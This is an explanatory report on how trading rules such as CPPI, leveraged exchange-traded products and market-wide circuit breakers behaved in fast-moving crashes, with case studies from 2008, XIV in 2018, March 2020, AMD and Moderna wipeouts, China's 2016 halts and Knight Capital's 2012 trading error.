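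The losses are also smaller when slow trading is the only cause. In the example with a multiplier of 12, monthly trading and 20% volatility, the portfolios that missed their guarantee of 1,000 fell short by 26 on average. With four times as many trading dates, the average shortfall was about 6.

A multiplier of 12 is extreme, but ordinary multipliers can also be risky. The formula can be applied to a multiplier of 4 and monthly trading for a year, using Balder and colleagues' figures for the interest rate and expected return. The chance of missing the guarantee is then about three in a million at 20% volatility, but 8% at 40% volatility. A bank that set the multiplier in a quiet year could see the risk go from negligible to serious without any jump in prices, especially if the product held hedge funds that it could withdraw from only once a month.

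Cont and Tankov object to this approach because nobody can predict how often a manager will be able to trade while prices are falling. The crash of 1987, when portfolio insurers quickly fell behind on their sales, supports this objection.

### Selling the risk on

A bank could keep the gap risk and charge for it. Khuman and Constantinou note that the management fees on CPPI products partly pay for this risk. The bank could also buy puts that would gain value only in a very sharp fall. But according to Pain and Rand, few such puts existed for the assets that had recently become popular in CPPI products, such as hedge funds and structured credit.

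Some banks therefore sold the risk to investors in the form of gap notes, also called crash notes. The investor lends the bank money for one to five years and receives more interest than usual, but loses part of the loan if the market drops by more than a set amount in a single day. Because the bank already holds the investor's money, it does not have to collect a payment during a crash.

GlobalCapital's *Rise In CPPI Issuance Sees Emergence Of Gap Risk Notes* puts the usual trigger for these notes at a one-day fall of 15% to 20% in share indices. Cont and Tankov give a 5% fall as an example and report that the notes typically paid 1 percentage point a year above LIBOR, the rate at which banks lent to each other.

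This extra interest gives a second estimate of how likely a jump is, without relying on past prices. An extra 1% a year is fair compensation for a once-in-a-hundred-years event if the investor loses the whole loan when the trigger is hit, or for a once-in-fifty-years event if the investor loses half. Investors usually want more than the average loss for taking this kind of risk, so they probably expected the event to be rarer. Cont and Tankov proposed using these market rates to price gap risk. But GlobalCapital reports that the notes were hard to trade, and prices from such a thin market reflect only a few people's opinions.

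It isn't clear how much of the risk left the banks. Pain and Rand heard that insurers and reinsurers had taken on some of it, and that private banks and funds had bought some of the notes. They thought the notes were not very common, partly because buyers needed so much documentation to understand them. The issuing banks probably still held most of the gap risk when the crisis came.

The notes were also an imperfect hedge. A gap note on a share index pays the bank after a very large one-day fall in the share market, but not if a hedge fund loses 30% in a month while withdrawals are closed, or if the index falls by 8% on each of three days and the manager can't sell. Pain and Rand describe an even looser hedge, in which banks with commodity products issued another kind of commodity-linked debt to offset some of their gap risk.

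### Credit products and the jump at default

From 2004, banks also applied the CPPI rule to credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. Balder and colleagues trace the first such product to ABN Amro in April 2004, and Cont and Tankov mention notes that BNP Paribas issued in 2005. The risky asset was a portfolio of corporate bonds or credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. A CPPI fund usually sold this insurance, so it collected premiums and paid out when a company defaulted.

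Price jumps are debatable in shares but unavoidable in credit, because a bond loses much of its value as soon as the company defaults. *An Overview of Portfolio Insurances*, a European Commission report by Joossens and Schoutens (2008), put creditors' historical recovery rate at between 20% and 50%. Cont and Tankov concluded that for credit products the assumption of continuous prices was "simply not tenable".

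The effect of one default depends on what the fund holds. The iTraxx Europe index covers 125 companies. If creditors recover 40%, one default costs the index 60% of 1/125, or 0.48%, which is too little to break the floor at any reasonable multiplier. But some products took on only the first losses. *Guaranteed to take the credit*, an article in the financial trade press, mentions a ten-year product from the French bank Ixis, linked to the slice of the index that absorbs the first 3% of losses. One default would cost that slice 0.48% out of 3%, or 16% of its value. Two companies defaulting together would cost it 32%, enough to break the floor of any CPPI product with a multiplier above about 3.1.

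Credit products could also suffer from slow trading. In August 2007, when credit markets became unusually illiquid, Pain and Rand's contacts found it "not always easy" to reduce CPPI holdings. By March 2008, gap risk had led to losses in only a handful of CPPI products, counting all types. The contacts thought the most vulnerable products were those tied to a single hedge fund that specialised in structured credit.

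Joossens and Schoutens compare credit CPPI with the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which banks introduced in 2006. A CPDO reverses the CPPI rule. It takes more risk when it falls behind its target, up to a typical limit of 15 times its value, and stops taking risk once it has earned enough to meet all its promised payments. If its value drops to a set level, often 10% of the original investment, it closes and the investor receives what is left. The investor pays for any gap, which the bank would cover in a CPPI product. In April 2007, the bank UBS estimated the chance of such an early closure at 0.31%, using a simplified model that assumed normally distributed returns, which make large jumps almost impossible.

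### Cash-lock in 2008

The 2008 crash was deeper than the 1987 crash but took longer. Blees (2009) reports in *Rays of hope* that the main Australian share index fell by 35.9% between 12 September 2008 and 6 March 2009. On its worst day in 2008, the American S&P 500 fell by about 9%. A CPPI product with a multiplier of 4 can survive a fall of up to 25% between trades, so most managers of share-based products had time to sell.

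The selling protected the floor but shrank the cushion. Balder and colleagues show that if the manager trades continually, the cushion changes roughly in line with the price raised to the power of the multiplier, m, and shrinks further when prices are volatile. If the price falls to 64.1% of its starting value, a product with a multiplier of 4 therefore keeps at most 0.641^4, or 17%, of its cushion. In theory the cushion never runs out, but many contracts moved everything into bonds once it fell below a set level, and the product then stayed in cash-lock until it matured.

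Falling interest rates made this worse. When rates fall, the bond that will repay the investor costs more, and the floor rises. In Pain and Rand's example, a cut in the interest rate from 3% to 2% raises the initial cost of the promised £100 from £74.40 to £82.03. The cushion shrinks from £25.60 to about £20, even after counting the gain on the fund's bonds. With a multiplier of 3, the manager must then sell almost £16 of shares even though their price has not changed. Central banks cut rates sharply in the autumn of 2008, while share prices were falling.

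Nobody seems to have published a complete count of the products that went into cash-lock. SRP, a data service that tracks investment products for private savers, listed 2,099 CPPI products in 25 countries, with total sales of $168 billion. It thought a significant proportion had "almost certainly" gone into cash-lock, but gave no number. Blees found that most CPPI products in Australia held only cash by mid-2009, apart from a few very cautious ones.

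The most exact figures come from Canada. They cover principal-protected notes, which promise investors their money back at maturity. Many of these followed the CPPI rule or something close to it, moving gradually from shares or funds into bonds as values fell. In December 2008, Investment Executive published an analyst's list of notes that had converted entirely to bonds:

| Bank | Notes converted to bonds |
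|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Canada | 57 |
| CIBC | 31 |
| National Bank of Canada | 16 |
| Bank of Nova Scotia | 15 |
| TD Bank | 1 |
| Bank of Montreal | 0 |

That makes 120 notes at these six banks. finiki's *Structured product*, an article in a Canadian investors' wiki, gives a total of 169 at twelve institutions by the end of the month. The Bank of Montreal had none because it had recently changed its notes to always keep a minimum holding in the risky asset.

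There is much less evidence about products that fell through their floors. A director at Barclays told SRP that "some could have fallen through", but this was a guess about the market, not a report of a case. Banks had little reason to publicise such losses. If a product ended below its floor, the bank would cover the difference and investors would still receive the promised sum. The low number of known breaches therefore shows that investors rarely suffered from gap risk, but breaches may have been more common than that number suggests.

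### What the guarantee cost investors

Canadian investors experienced no defaults on the guarantees up to December 2008. Buyers of protected notes from the American investment bank Lehman Brothers did face a default, because the guarantee was only a promise by Lehman, which went bankrupt in September 2008.

A real put could also fail. Blees describes an Australian fund of hedge funds whose investors had a put from UBS that protected all of their capital until 2015. When several of the hedge funds stopped withdrawals in 2008, the fund had to stop them too. Under the contract this was an "extraordinary event", and the put lapsed. The investors had paid UBS to bear the risk of a fall in value, but they still bore the risk that the fund would stop withdrawals, which is most likely when values fall.

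Most investors lost out from the 2008 crash by missing the recovery. The Australian index rose 27% between 6 March and 17 July 2009, but a product in cash-lock gained nothing from the rise. Barclays' Dutch customers had €60 million in one such product and faced waiting more than seven years to get it back, until the bank offered to move them into another product. The Australian firm Perpetual let its customers back into the market if they paid in another 15 cents for each dollar they had invested.

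In *Broadening horizons* (Blees, 2008), Suzanne Salter of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia explained that so many people bought CPPI products because puts had become very expensive and CPPI looked cheaper. But an investor who holds shares and a put gains if the market falls and then recovers, while a CPPI investor may be left with only the guaranteed sum. In 1987, Grossman had made a similar point about the hidden cost of synthetic puts.

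Investors did not lose the whole of the missed recovery, though. Someone holding a note that traded at 80 cents on the dollar with three years left could wait and receive the full dollar, a return of about 7.7% a year with no exposure to shares. Many of these investors had also lost less during the fall than they would have lost by holding the shares. The Bank of Montreal's representative told Investment Executive that the notes had done exactly what they were supposed to do. That is true of the guarantee, but many buyers had also expected to share in any rise. When the Canadian industry regulator reviewed the dealers' marketing material in 2009, it found that most of it left out some key information, such as the possibility of conversion to bonds.

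A simpler product, CPPI with a multiplier of 1, would have avoided both gap risk and cash-lock because it never trades. In simulations by Khuman and Constantinou, CPPI with a multiplier of 4 and daily trading paid more than this product on average, by 1.7% in the calmer market and 4.6% in the more volatile one. But a few very good runs raised the average a lot. In the median run, CPPI paid 1.6% less than the simple product in the calmer market and almost 10% less in the more volatile one. So in more than half of the runs, investors would have been better off without the trading rule, even before fees.

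The crash of March 2020 was much faster than that of 2008, which makes it a better test of gap risk. The S&P 500 fell by about 12% on 16 March, its worst day since 1987. A CPPI portfolio that held the index and traded once a day would have fallen through its floor that day only if its multiplier was above 8. This threshold is calculated from the index, not observed in actual products. It suggests that a multiplier of 4 or 5 left a reasonable margin for large share indices, but the calculation does not cover funds that were harder to sell.

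### Multipliers that change

Banks responded to cash-lock by changing the rule. The Bank of Montreal, for example, used a minimum holding of shares, which lets investors benefit from any recovery but brings back a risk that CPPI was designed to remove. If a product still holds shares when its cushion is gone, even a small fall in their price takes it below the floor, without any jump or delay. The bank has to cover the shortfall and will charge for it. Blees found annual fees of about 0.7% for traditional CPPI in Australia and up to 3% for some of the newer products, which also guaranteed only part of the investor's money.

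Another option was to vary the multiplier. Pain and Rand describe products that lowered it when volatility rose, often with an upper limit based on stress tests. A banker at RBS told SRP about a related strategy that set the holding in shares according to the volatility of the previous 20 days. The holding could fall to zero in very turbulent markets, but it would rise again once the market calmed, so there was no permanent cash-lock. The banker argued that because markets tend to rise steadily and fall violently, the strategy would hold more shares at the right times.

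This rule probably works well when trouble builds up over weeks, as it did in 2008. It works badly against a sudden jump in a calm market, because that is when it holds the most shares. A 20-day average also responds slowly to changes, which adds to the reaction delay. And if many funds use similar measures, a rise in volatility will make them all sell at once, which is the kind of feedback Grossman warned about.

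In more recent work, researchers try to allow for jumps from the start. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* begins with a simulation of ordinary CPPI on the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2013, with a fixed multiplier of 10. The portfolio falls through its floor in 2008, moves entirely into the safe asset and so misses the recovery. With a multiplier of 10, the portfolio breaches its floor only if the index falls by more than 10% between trades. The index did not fall that far on any single day in 2008, so the breach probably depends on trading less often than daily.

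The proposed rule instead lets the multiplier vary over time, and its best value depends on how often prices jump and by how much. The manager also keeps some shares after a breach rather than moving everything into the safe asset. Since the cushion is then negative, the multiplier must also be negative for their product, the amount held in shares, to be positive.

To find the best multiplier, the paper assumes an investor who dislikes losses but becomes willing to gamble once below the guarantee, as people often are in psychological experiments. In its numerical examples, the resulting multiplier avoids gap risk for the whole life of the product, but those examples assume that the manager knows how the jumps behave. The benefit of continuing to hold shares after a breach is also questionable. The portfolio has a chance to recover, but if prices keep falling, the shortfall grows, and a bank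 that has guaranteed the floor must cover it.

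## Leveraged products that lost everything in a day

Issuers of some exchange-traded products promise a fixed multiple of an asset's daily return. When a company's shares rise by 1%, a 3x long product on them gains 3% and a 3x short product loses 3%. Traders buy these products to speculate, but the trading rule behind them is CPPI with a floor of zero. The cushion is the product's whole value, and the multiplier is the promised multiple. If the product is worth 100, it must start each day with 300 in shares if it is 3x long, or a bet of 300 against them if it is 3x short.

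A 3x long product reaches zero if the shares fall by a third before anyone can trade, which is the usual 1/m limit. For a short product the danger is a rise. If the product is worth V and the shares rise by a fraction x in one step, then

new value = V(1 − 3x)

and nothing is left when x is one third.

As with CPPI, rebalancing protects the product if the move is gradual. Three daily rises of 10% take a 3x short product from 100 to 70, 49 and then 34.3, but the same 33.1% rise in one step leaves only 0.7. The protection requires a lot of trading, though. After the first 10% rise, the bet against the shares has grown to 330, but a product worth 70 may bet only 210, so the issuer has to buy back 120. If L is the promised multiple, with a minus sign for short products, the general rule is

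purchases after a rise of x = L(L − 1) × x × V

This is positive for every short product and for every long product with a multiple above 1, so they all buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Unlike CPPI with a multiplier of 1, a 1x short product has to trade, because its short position grows as its value shrinks. It loses everything if the price doubles between two adjustments.

Investors in a leveraged product cannot lose more than they paid. The issuer or its counterparty bank bears any further loss, just as a bank covers the shortfall in a CPPI product.

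### AMD's opening price

GraniteShares, which specialises in leveraged products, had a 3x short product on the chip designer AMD. It was listed in London and Italy and held about $3 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *AMD Product’s Total Wipeout Offers Warning as Firms Seek 3x ETFs* (2025). On Monday 6 October 2025, AMD announced a deal to supply OpenAI with chips for 6 gigawatts of computing capacity.

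AMD's shares had closed at $164.67 on Friday, so the product would be worth nothing at $219.56. Storyboard18's *AMD stock soars on AI chip pact with OpenAI* (2025) reported that the shares were up 25% in early trading, about 85 minutes before the exchange opened. The opening price comes from RTTNews' *AMD Stock Soars Over 26% After Announcing AI Infrastructure Deal With OpenAI* (2025) and the closing price from Sun (2025). The last column applies the formula above to Friday's position.

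| Time in New York | AMD's price | Rise since Friday | Value left in a 3x short product |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8:04 | about $206 | 25% | 25% |
| 9:30 (opening price) | $226.32 | 37.4% | none (−12%) |
| High, soon after the opening | $226.71 | 37.7% | none (−13%) |
| Close | $203.71 | 23.7% | 29% |

Nearly all of the rise came before the exchange opened, and the price then fell for most of the day.

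The product had a safeguard against large moves during the day. It followed an index whose rules (Solactive, 2021) call for an extra reset once the shares have risen more than 16.67% since the last close, which is half the rise that would wipe out the product. If the shares climb gradually, the product still has about half its value at the reset, and a further rise of a third would then wipe it out. The reset price is the highest price in the ten minutes after the trigger.

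On 6 October the first price of the day was already past both the reset level and the level at which the product was worth nothing. GraniteShares' termination notice, *GRSH* (2025), records that Solactive ended the index at 15:40:47 Central European time because its calculated level was below zero. That was just over ten minutes after the New York opening, which fits the ten-minute window.

Without the extra reset, the product would have survived. It would have lost about 71% if it had rebalanced only at the close, because AMD gave back more than a third of its rise during the day. The reset locked in the loss at the worst price of the morning. It would have helped on a day when the shares opened 17% higher and kept climbing, but nobody can know at 9:30 whether they will keep climbing.

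Rebalancing before the opening might have saved some of the product's value. If the issuer had reset the position when AMD was up 25%, a quarter of the value would have remained. AMD rose about another 10% by the opening, which would have reduced that quarter by 30%, but the product would have recovered to about 26% of Friday's value by the close. The issuer would have had to buy about $9 million of AMD shares in early trading, which was probably feasible given the heavy interest that day. At least part of the move was therefore a jump only because the rule waited for the exchange to open, and anyone able to trade earlier could have reacted to that part. However, the price may have jumped most of the way to 25% as soon as the news came out, and trading sooner would not have helped with that.

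The product's trades did not contribute to AMD's rise. Its bet against AMD was worth about $12 million at the opening price, while investors traded more than $42 billion of AMD shares by mid-afternoon.

### Two more failures in 2026

GraniteShares' 3x short product on the vaccine maker Moderna failed in the same way on 19 August 2026. The Star's *Moderna’s 177% surge burns shorts* (2026) reports that Moderna's shares rose 177% that day after good results from a cancer vaccine trial. GraniteShares' *Securityholder Notification* (2026) records the reset nine seconds after the opening and the end of the observation period about ten minutes later, with the index at zero. A rise of 177% would have wiped out even a 1x short product. For a 3x product, the formula gives a loss of 5.3 times its value, though investors bear the loss only up to that value.

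A month earlier, on 14 July, shares in the carmaker Lucid fell by 50%, exactly the fall that wipes out a 2x long product. Benzinga (2026) reports that the swap counterparty of GraniteShares' 2x long Lucid fund used its contractual right to end the position. GraniteShares' *Fund Delisting* (2026) confirms that the fund closed out at a loss that made its net asset value negative. Benzinga describes the closure as the first shutdown of an American single-stock leveraged fund.

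In Cont and Tankov's model, fitted to Microsoft, a sudden fall of a third happens on average once every 185,000 years. Within eleven months, two of GraniteShares' short products were hit by sudden rises of more than a third. The comparison is loose, because these were rises in different shares, and Solactive's list covers dozens of companies, any of which could have had such a rise. But a multiplier of 3 that looks very cautious for a share index is not cautious for a single company that can announce a drug trial or a huge contract overnight.

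### XIV and the purchases at the end of the day

The bank Credit Suisse issued XIV, a note that let investors bet on calm markets. The VIX index uses option prices to estimate how much volatility investors expect in the S&P 500 over the next month, and traders can buy and sell futures on it. XIV was designed to deliver the opposite of the daily return on an index of short-term VIX futures, so it was a 1x short product and would lose everything if the futures doubled in a day.

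On Monday 5 February 2018, these products lost nearly everything. The S&P 500 fell by about 4%, and the VIX had its largest daily rise since the 1987 crash, according to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), an analysis by the Bank for International Settlements. The most detailed timings are investors' allegations in a lawsuit, which the Second Circuit, an American appeals court, set out in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021). The last two columns are calculated from these values and the 1x short rule, assuming that nobody had adjusted the position since the previous day.

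| Time | Value of one note | Rise in the futures index | Share of the futures position to buy back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | $108.37 | | |
| 16:00 | $72.59 | 33% | 50% |
| 16:09 | about $20 | about 82% | 90% |
| 16:15 | just over $4 | 96% | 98% |

The issuers of such products adjusted their positions once a day, shortly before publishing the products' values at 16:15. At 16:00, after the stock market had closed, XIV's position already required buying back half of the futures sold. Each further rise in the futures price increased the number that still had to be bought.

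Issuers of products that bet on higher volatility also had to buy futures. L(L − 1) is 2 for both a 2x long product and a 1x short product, so their issuers had to buy the same amount per dollar invested, even though their investors had opposite views. The BIS counted about $4 billion in a selection of these products at the end of 2017. If all of it was in 2x long and 1x short products, a 33% rise in the futures would require purchases of about $2.6 billion.

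*Is the tail wagging the dog?* (2018), a post on the Bank of England staff blog *Bank Underground*, cites estimates from the Bank's market contacts that issuers needed to buy between 120,000 and 250,000 VIX futures contracts, or 55% to 110% of a normal day's trading. The BIS found that 115,862 contracts, about a quarter of the market, traded in one minute at 16:08. The investors' complaint attributes more than 105,000 contracts over fifteen minutes to Credit Suisse alone.

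Other traders knew that the purchases were coming. From about 15:30, prices showed signs of buying ahead of them, which made the eventual purchases larger. Central Bank News (2018) reported that Claudio Borio of the BIS compared the episode to portfolio insurance in 1987. The purchases also put more pressure on share prices, because dealers who sold VIX futures to the issuers hedged by selling S&P 500 futures.

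There is strong evidence that the products' trades drove the last part of the rise. The BIS estimated that the VIX rose far more than expectations of future volatility did, and the futures index's gain grew from 33% to 96% in the fifteen minutes when the issuers were buying. According to the complaint, VIX futures usually rise 15% to 25% when shares fall 4%. XIV would ordinarily have lost up to a quarter of its value on such a day, but it lost 96%. The BIS puts the loss at 84%, which matches the after-hours fall in the note's market price from $99 to $15 reported in *XIV hedging rule helped protect Credit Suisse*.

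The investors allege that Credit Suisse deliberately caused the collapse and profited from it. The BIS describes the same purchases as mechanical, and the rule would have required them whatever the bank intended. The appeals court revived part of the case, and in March 2026 the investors filed Cohen Milstein's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

### The termination clause

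Credit Suisse had the right to end the XIV notes if their value dropped to 20% or less of the previous day's close. If the futures had more than doubled, the notes would have been worth zero and the bank would have had to bear any further loss on its hedges. The clause therefore left a safety margin of 20% of the previous close. By 16:15, within minutes of the notes passing the trigger, only about 4% was left, a fifth of the original margin.

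From mid-2016 the bank could also require buyers of new notes to supply it with matching hedges, which moved some of the gap risk to them. It announced the termination the next day and paid investors $5.99 a note on 21 February. Investors lost about $1.8 billion, according to the complaint. The termination clause protected the bank but made investors' losses permanent, much as cash-lock did for CPPI investors in 2008.

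### Watching more closely

AMD would have risen just as much without the short product. XIV's loss depended on how much money was in XIV and similar products, and XIV would probably have survived the day if they had held a tenth as much. This difference affects what better monitoring could have achieved.

Someone watching prices before the exchange opened could perhaps have saved a quarter of the AMD product's value. A lower multiple would have been more reliable, because a 2x short product would still have had about 25% of its value at the day's highest price, even if nobody had been watching.

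Monitoring clearly failed for XIV, but this mostly hurt people who bought after the collapse. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which calculated the futures index, had a quality check called Auto Hold that kept publishing the old value if a new one moved past certain thresholds. The SEC (2021) found that this froze the index at intervals between 16:00 and 17:08, and that staff could have released the hold but did not. The note's published value stayed between about $24 and $27 when it was worth just over $4. The termination level was $21.67, so anyone relying on the published figure would have thought XIV had survived. According to the complaint, investors bought more than $700 million of the notes in that hour. S&P Dow Jones Indices had never disclosed the feature, and it paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

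Accurate prices would have spared many of those buyers, but they would not have stopped the fall. Traders already knew which way the issuers would have to trade, and some bought ahead of them. The size of the coming purchases relative to the market was the useful thing to monitor, weeks or months in advance. The complaint alleges that Credit Suisse had this information. Its hedging had pushed up VIX futures in 2011, 2015 and 2016, and each episode was reported to a senior risk committee. The bank still offered another 16.3 million notes a week before the collapse, when about 10.8 million were outstanding.

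In *Notice of Filing of Amendment Nos. 1 and 3* (2021), the SEC approved a new 1x short fund on VIX futures. The manager committed to keeping its funds' trades to 10% of the contracts traded in any fifteen minutes, down from 25% in the original proposal. If the funds need to trade more, they start earlier or finish later. The exchange that applied to list the fund checked prices back to 2004 and estimated that the funds would have needed to do this only in February 2018 and March 2020.

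The limit reduces feedback but lengthens the reaction delay. While the fund waits to buy, its bet against volatility is still too large, and if futures keep rising for some other reason, it loses more than it would have by buying at once. The limit also applies only to funds from the same manager, so other issuers' funds can still all buy in the same fifteen minutes.

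## Trading halts and limits checked before each trade

After the 1987 crash, the SEC and the American exchanges agreed to stop all share trading whenever the market fell by a preset amount. In 2010 the SEC added a rule requiring brokers to check their orders against limits before the orders reach an exchange. Proposals for controlling AI agents borrow from both rules. The two rules differ most when events move fast, because a halt begins only after prices have fallen, while the broker's check happens before any money is at risk.

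### The American thresholds

The halts depend on how far the S&P 500 falls from its previous close. A fall of 7% stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 15:25. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next day. Some member firms must test their systems for a halt at least once a year, according to NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

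The idea came from the Presidential Task Force. In October 1987, late openings and jammed order systems had already halted some trading. The Task Force preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as quoted in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A pause also gives brokers time to ask clients for instructions and for more cash to cover losses, according to *Critical Market Crashes*. It might also help with the problem in Gennotte and Leland's model, where buyers stay away because they suspect the sellers know something. But *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and some of the largest losses.

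The exchanges adjusted the thresholds in response to events rather than deriving them from a theory. In 1988 they set them at 250 and 400 points on the Dow, equal to falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices then rose so much that even the higher thresholds of 1997, 350 and 550 points, soon amounted to small percentage falls. On 27 October 1997 a drop of only 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and the market closed for the day, down about 7%. The exchanges decided that the thresholds were too sensitive and raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without setting off a halt, so in 2012 the exchanges lowered the thresholds to their present levels. The MWCB Working Group, which consisted of exchanges and their regulator FINRA, with advisers from trading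 firms, describes the 2012 change as splitting the difference.

### Four halts in March 2020

The present thresholds first came into play at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The figures come from the MWCB Working Group.

| Day in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
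| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Before the stock exchange opened at 9:30 on the first three of these days, S&P 500 futures had already fallen 5%, the most the futures exchange then allowed overnight. On 16 March the index passed the 7% threshold one second after the opening, before most of its shares had traded on their main exchange. An investor who had waited for the opening to sell faced a sudden drop in price, then had to wait at least another 15 minutes because trading was halted.

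All four times, more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, but the futures exchange did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and manually halted trading about a minute later, by which time some 4,400 contracts had been traded.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market, since prices became less volatile after trading resumed. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the halts permanent, called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Volatility is usually highest at the opening and falls during the morning anyway, and some shares became more volatile after the halts. The SEC did accept that the halts had caused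 no apparent harm.

A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, was more favourable to halts. The federation presents it as support for them in its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to Investment Executive, the study found that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. However, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. Exchanges are not neutral judges of halts, because they design and run them. Four halts in ten days of the same crisis are also very little evidence.

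### China's four days

China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, after steep falls in share prices the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first threshold to the second in seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session lasted half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule indefinitely that day.

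The design of the halts gave investors a good reason to sell quickly, though shares might have fallen a long way on those two days without any halts. After the first halt, anyone still holding shares knew that a further fall of about two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. American officials had suspected something similar in 1997, when the two thresholds were also close together and the second one closed the market. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility and speculation.

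### Selling before the halt

If investors sell early because they expect a halt, the halt becomes more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models this effect without assuming panic or private information. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. If the price falls by a set percentage, trading stops for the rest of the day.

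While the market is open, the share price lies between the two groups' valuations, and depends on how much of the total wealth each group owns:

price = 1 ÷ (optimists' share of wealth ÷ optimists' valuation + pessimists' share of wealth ÷ pessimists' valuation)

Suppose the optimists own 90% of the wealth and value a share at 100, while the pessimists value it at 98. The price is about 99.8. If the market is about to close, the optimists who borrowed to buy shares sell until they have repaid their loans, because they could not sell after the close if bad news came. The pessimists then have to put all their wealth into shares, and they will do so only at their own valuation. The price therefore drops to 98, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth.

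Investors anticipate this, so the optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold. In the main example, dividends have a daily volatility of 3% and a 5% fall closes the market. Share price volatility never exceeds about 3.2% without a halt, but with one it reaches 6% near the threshold early in the day. The effect is stronger when pessimists own less of the market, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation.

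Because the rule itself changes how people trade, price records from before it existed will understate how often the market will reach the threshold. A regulator who relies on those records may set the threshold too close.

Halts also have benefits in the model. They make very large daily price swings less likely. If investors own enough safe assets for the optimists to hold the whole stock market without borrowing, a halt can also raise prices and reduce volatility. Chen and colleagues left out panic and unequal information, the usual reasons for having halts, so their model estimates the costs of halts better than the benefits.

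Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the predictions on trading data in the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the next threshold. As the market approached the threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and further sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because volatility also tends to rise in falling markets that have no halts.

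Other studies disagree about whether price limits, which restrict how far a single asset may move in a day, draw prices towards them. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes some research that found this "magnet effect" in Korean shares, but also describes Arak and Cook's finding that Treasury bond futures tended to turn back near their limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull of individual shares' upper limits became six times as strong, by one measure, when the market index was within 3% of a halt, though this result rests on a small group of shares.

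The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but did not go on to 7%, and on the four days with halts it never reached the second threshold of 13%. This evidence is also weak. On 16 March the index came within one percentage point of the second threshold. Three of the halts followed overnight falls, so investors had almost no time to sell ahead of them on the exchange. Only the 18 March halt followed a slide over a couple of hours, which is the situation the model describes.

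A magnet effect probably exists where thresholds are close and the market is volatile, as in China, and is small or absent at the present American thresholds. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of breaking down in March 2020 and would probably have coped without halts. Chen would set thresholds further away in more volatile markets and look for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as a fall in price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility, which reduces the magnet effect in its model.

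Halts also lengthen the reaction delay for anyone who relies on selling to protect a floor. A 15-minute halt is unlikely to break a floor by itself, since a CPPI portfolio with a multiplier of 4 fails only if shares reopen 25% lower. The closure after a 20% fall is more dangerous because it lasts at least until the next morning. Halts may still benefit other investors. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending a single share may not improve trading in that share but does help to stop trouble spreading to other shares in a falling market.

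### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software error made it buy and sell billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the details, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, reusing a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code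 to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected that the customers' orders were complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion in unintended share holdings and $3.15 billion in unintended short positions. Its trading moved prices. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. The final loss was over $460 million, which took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

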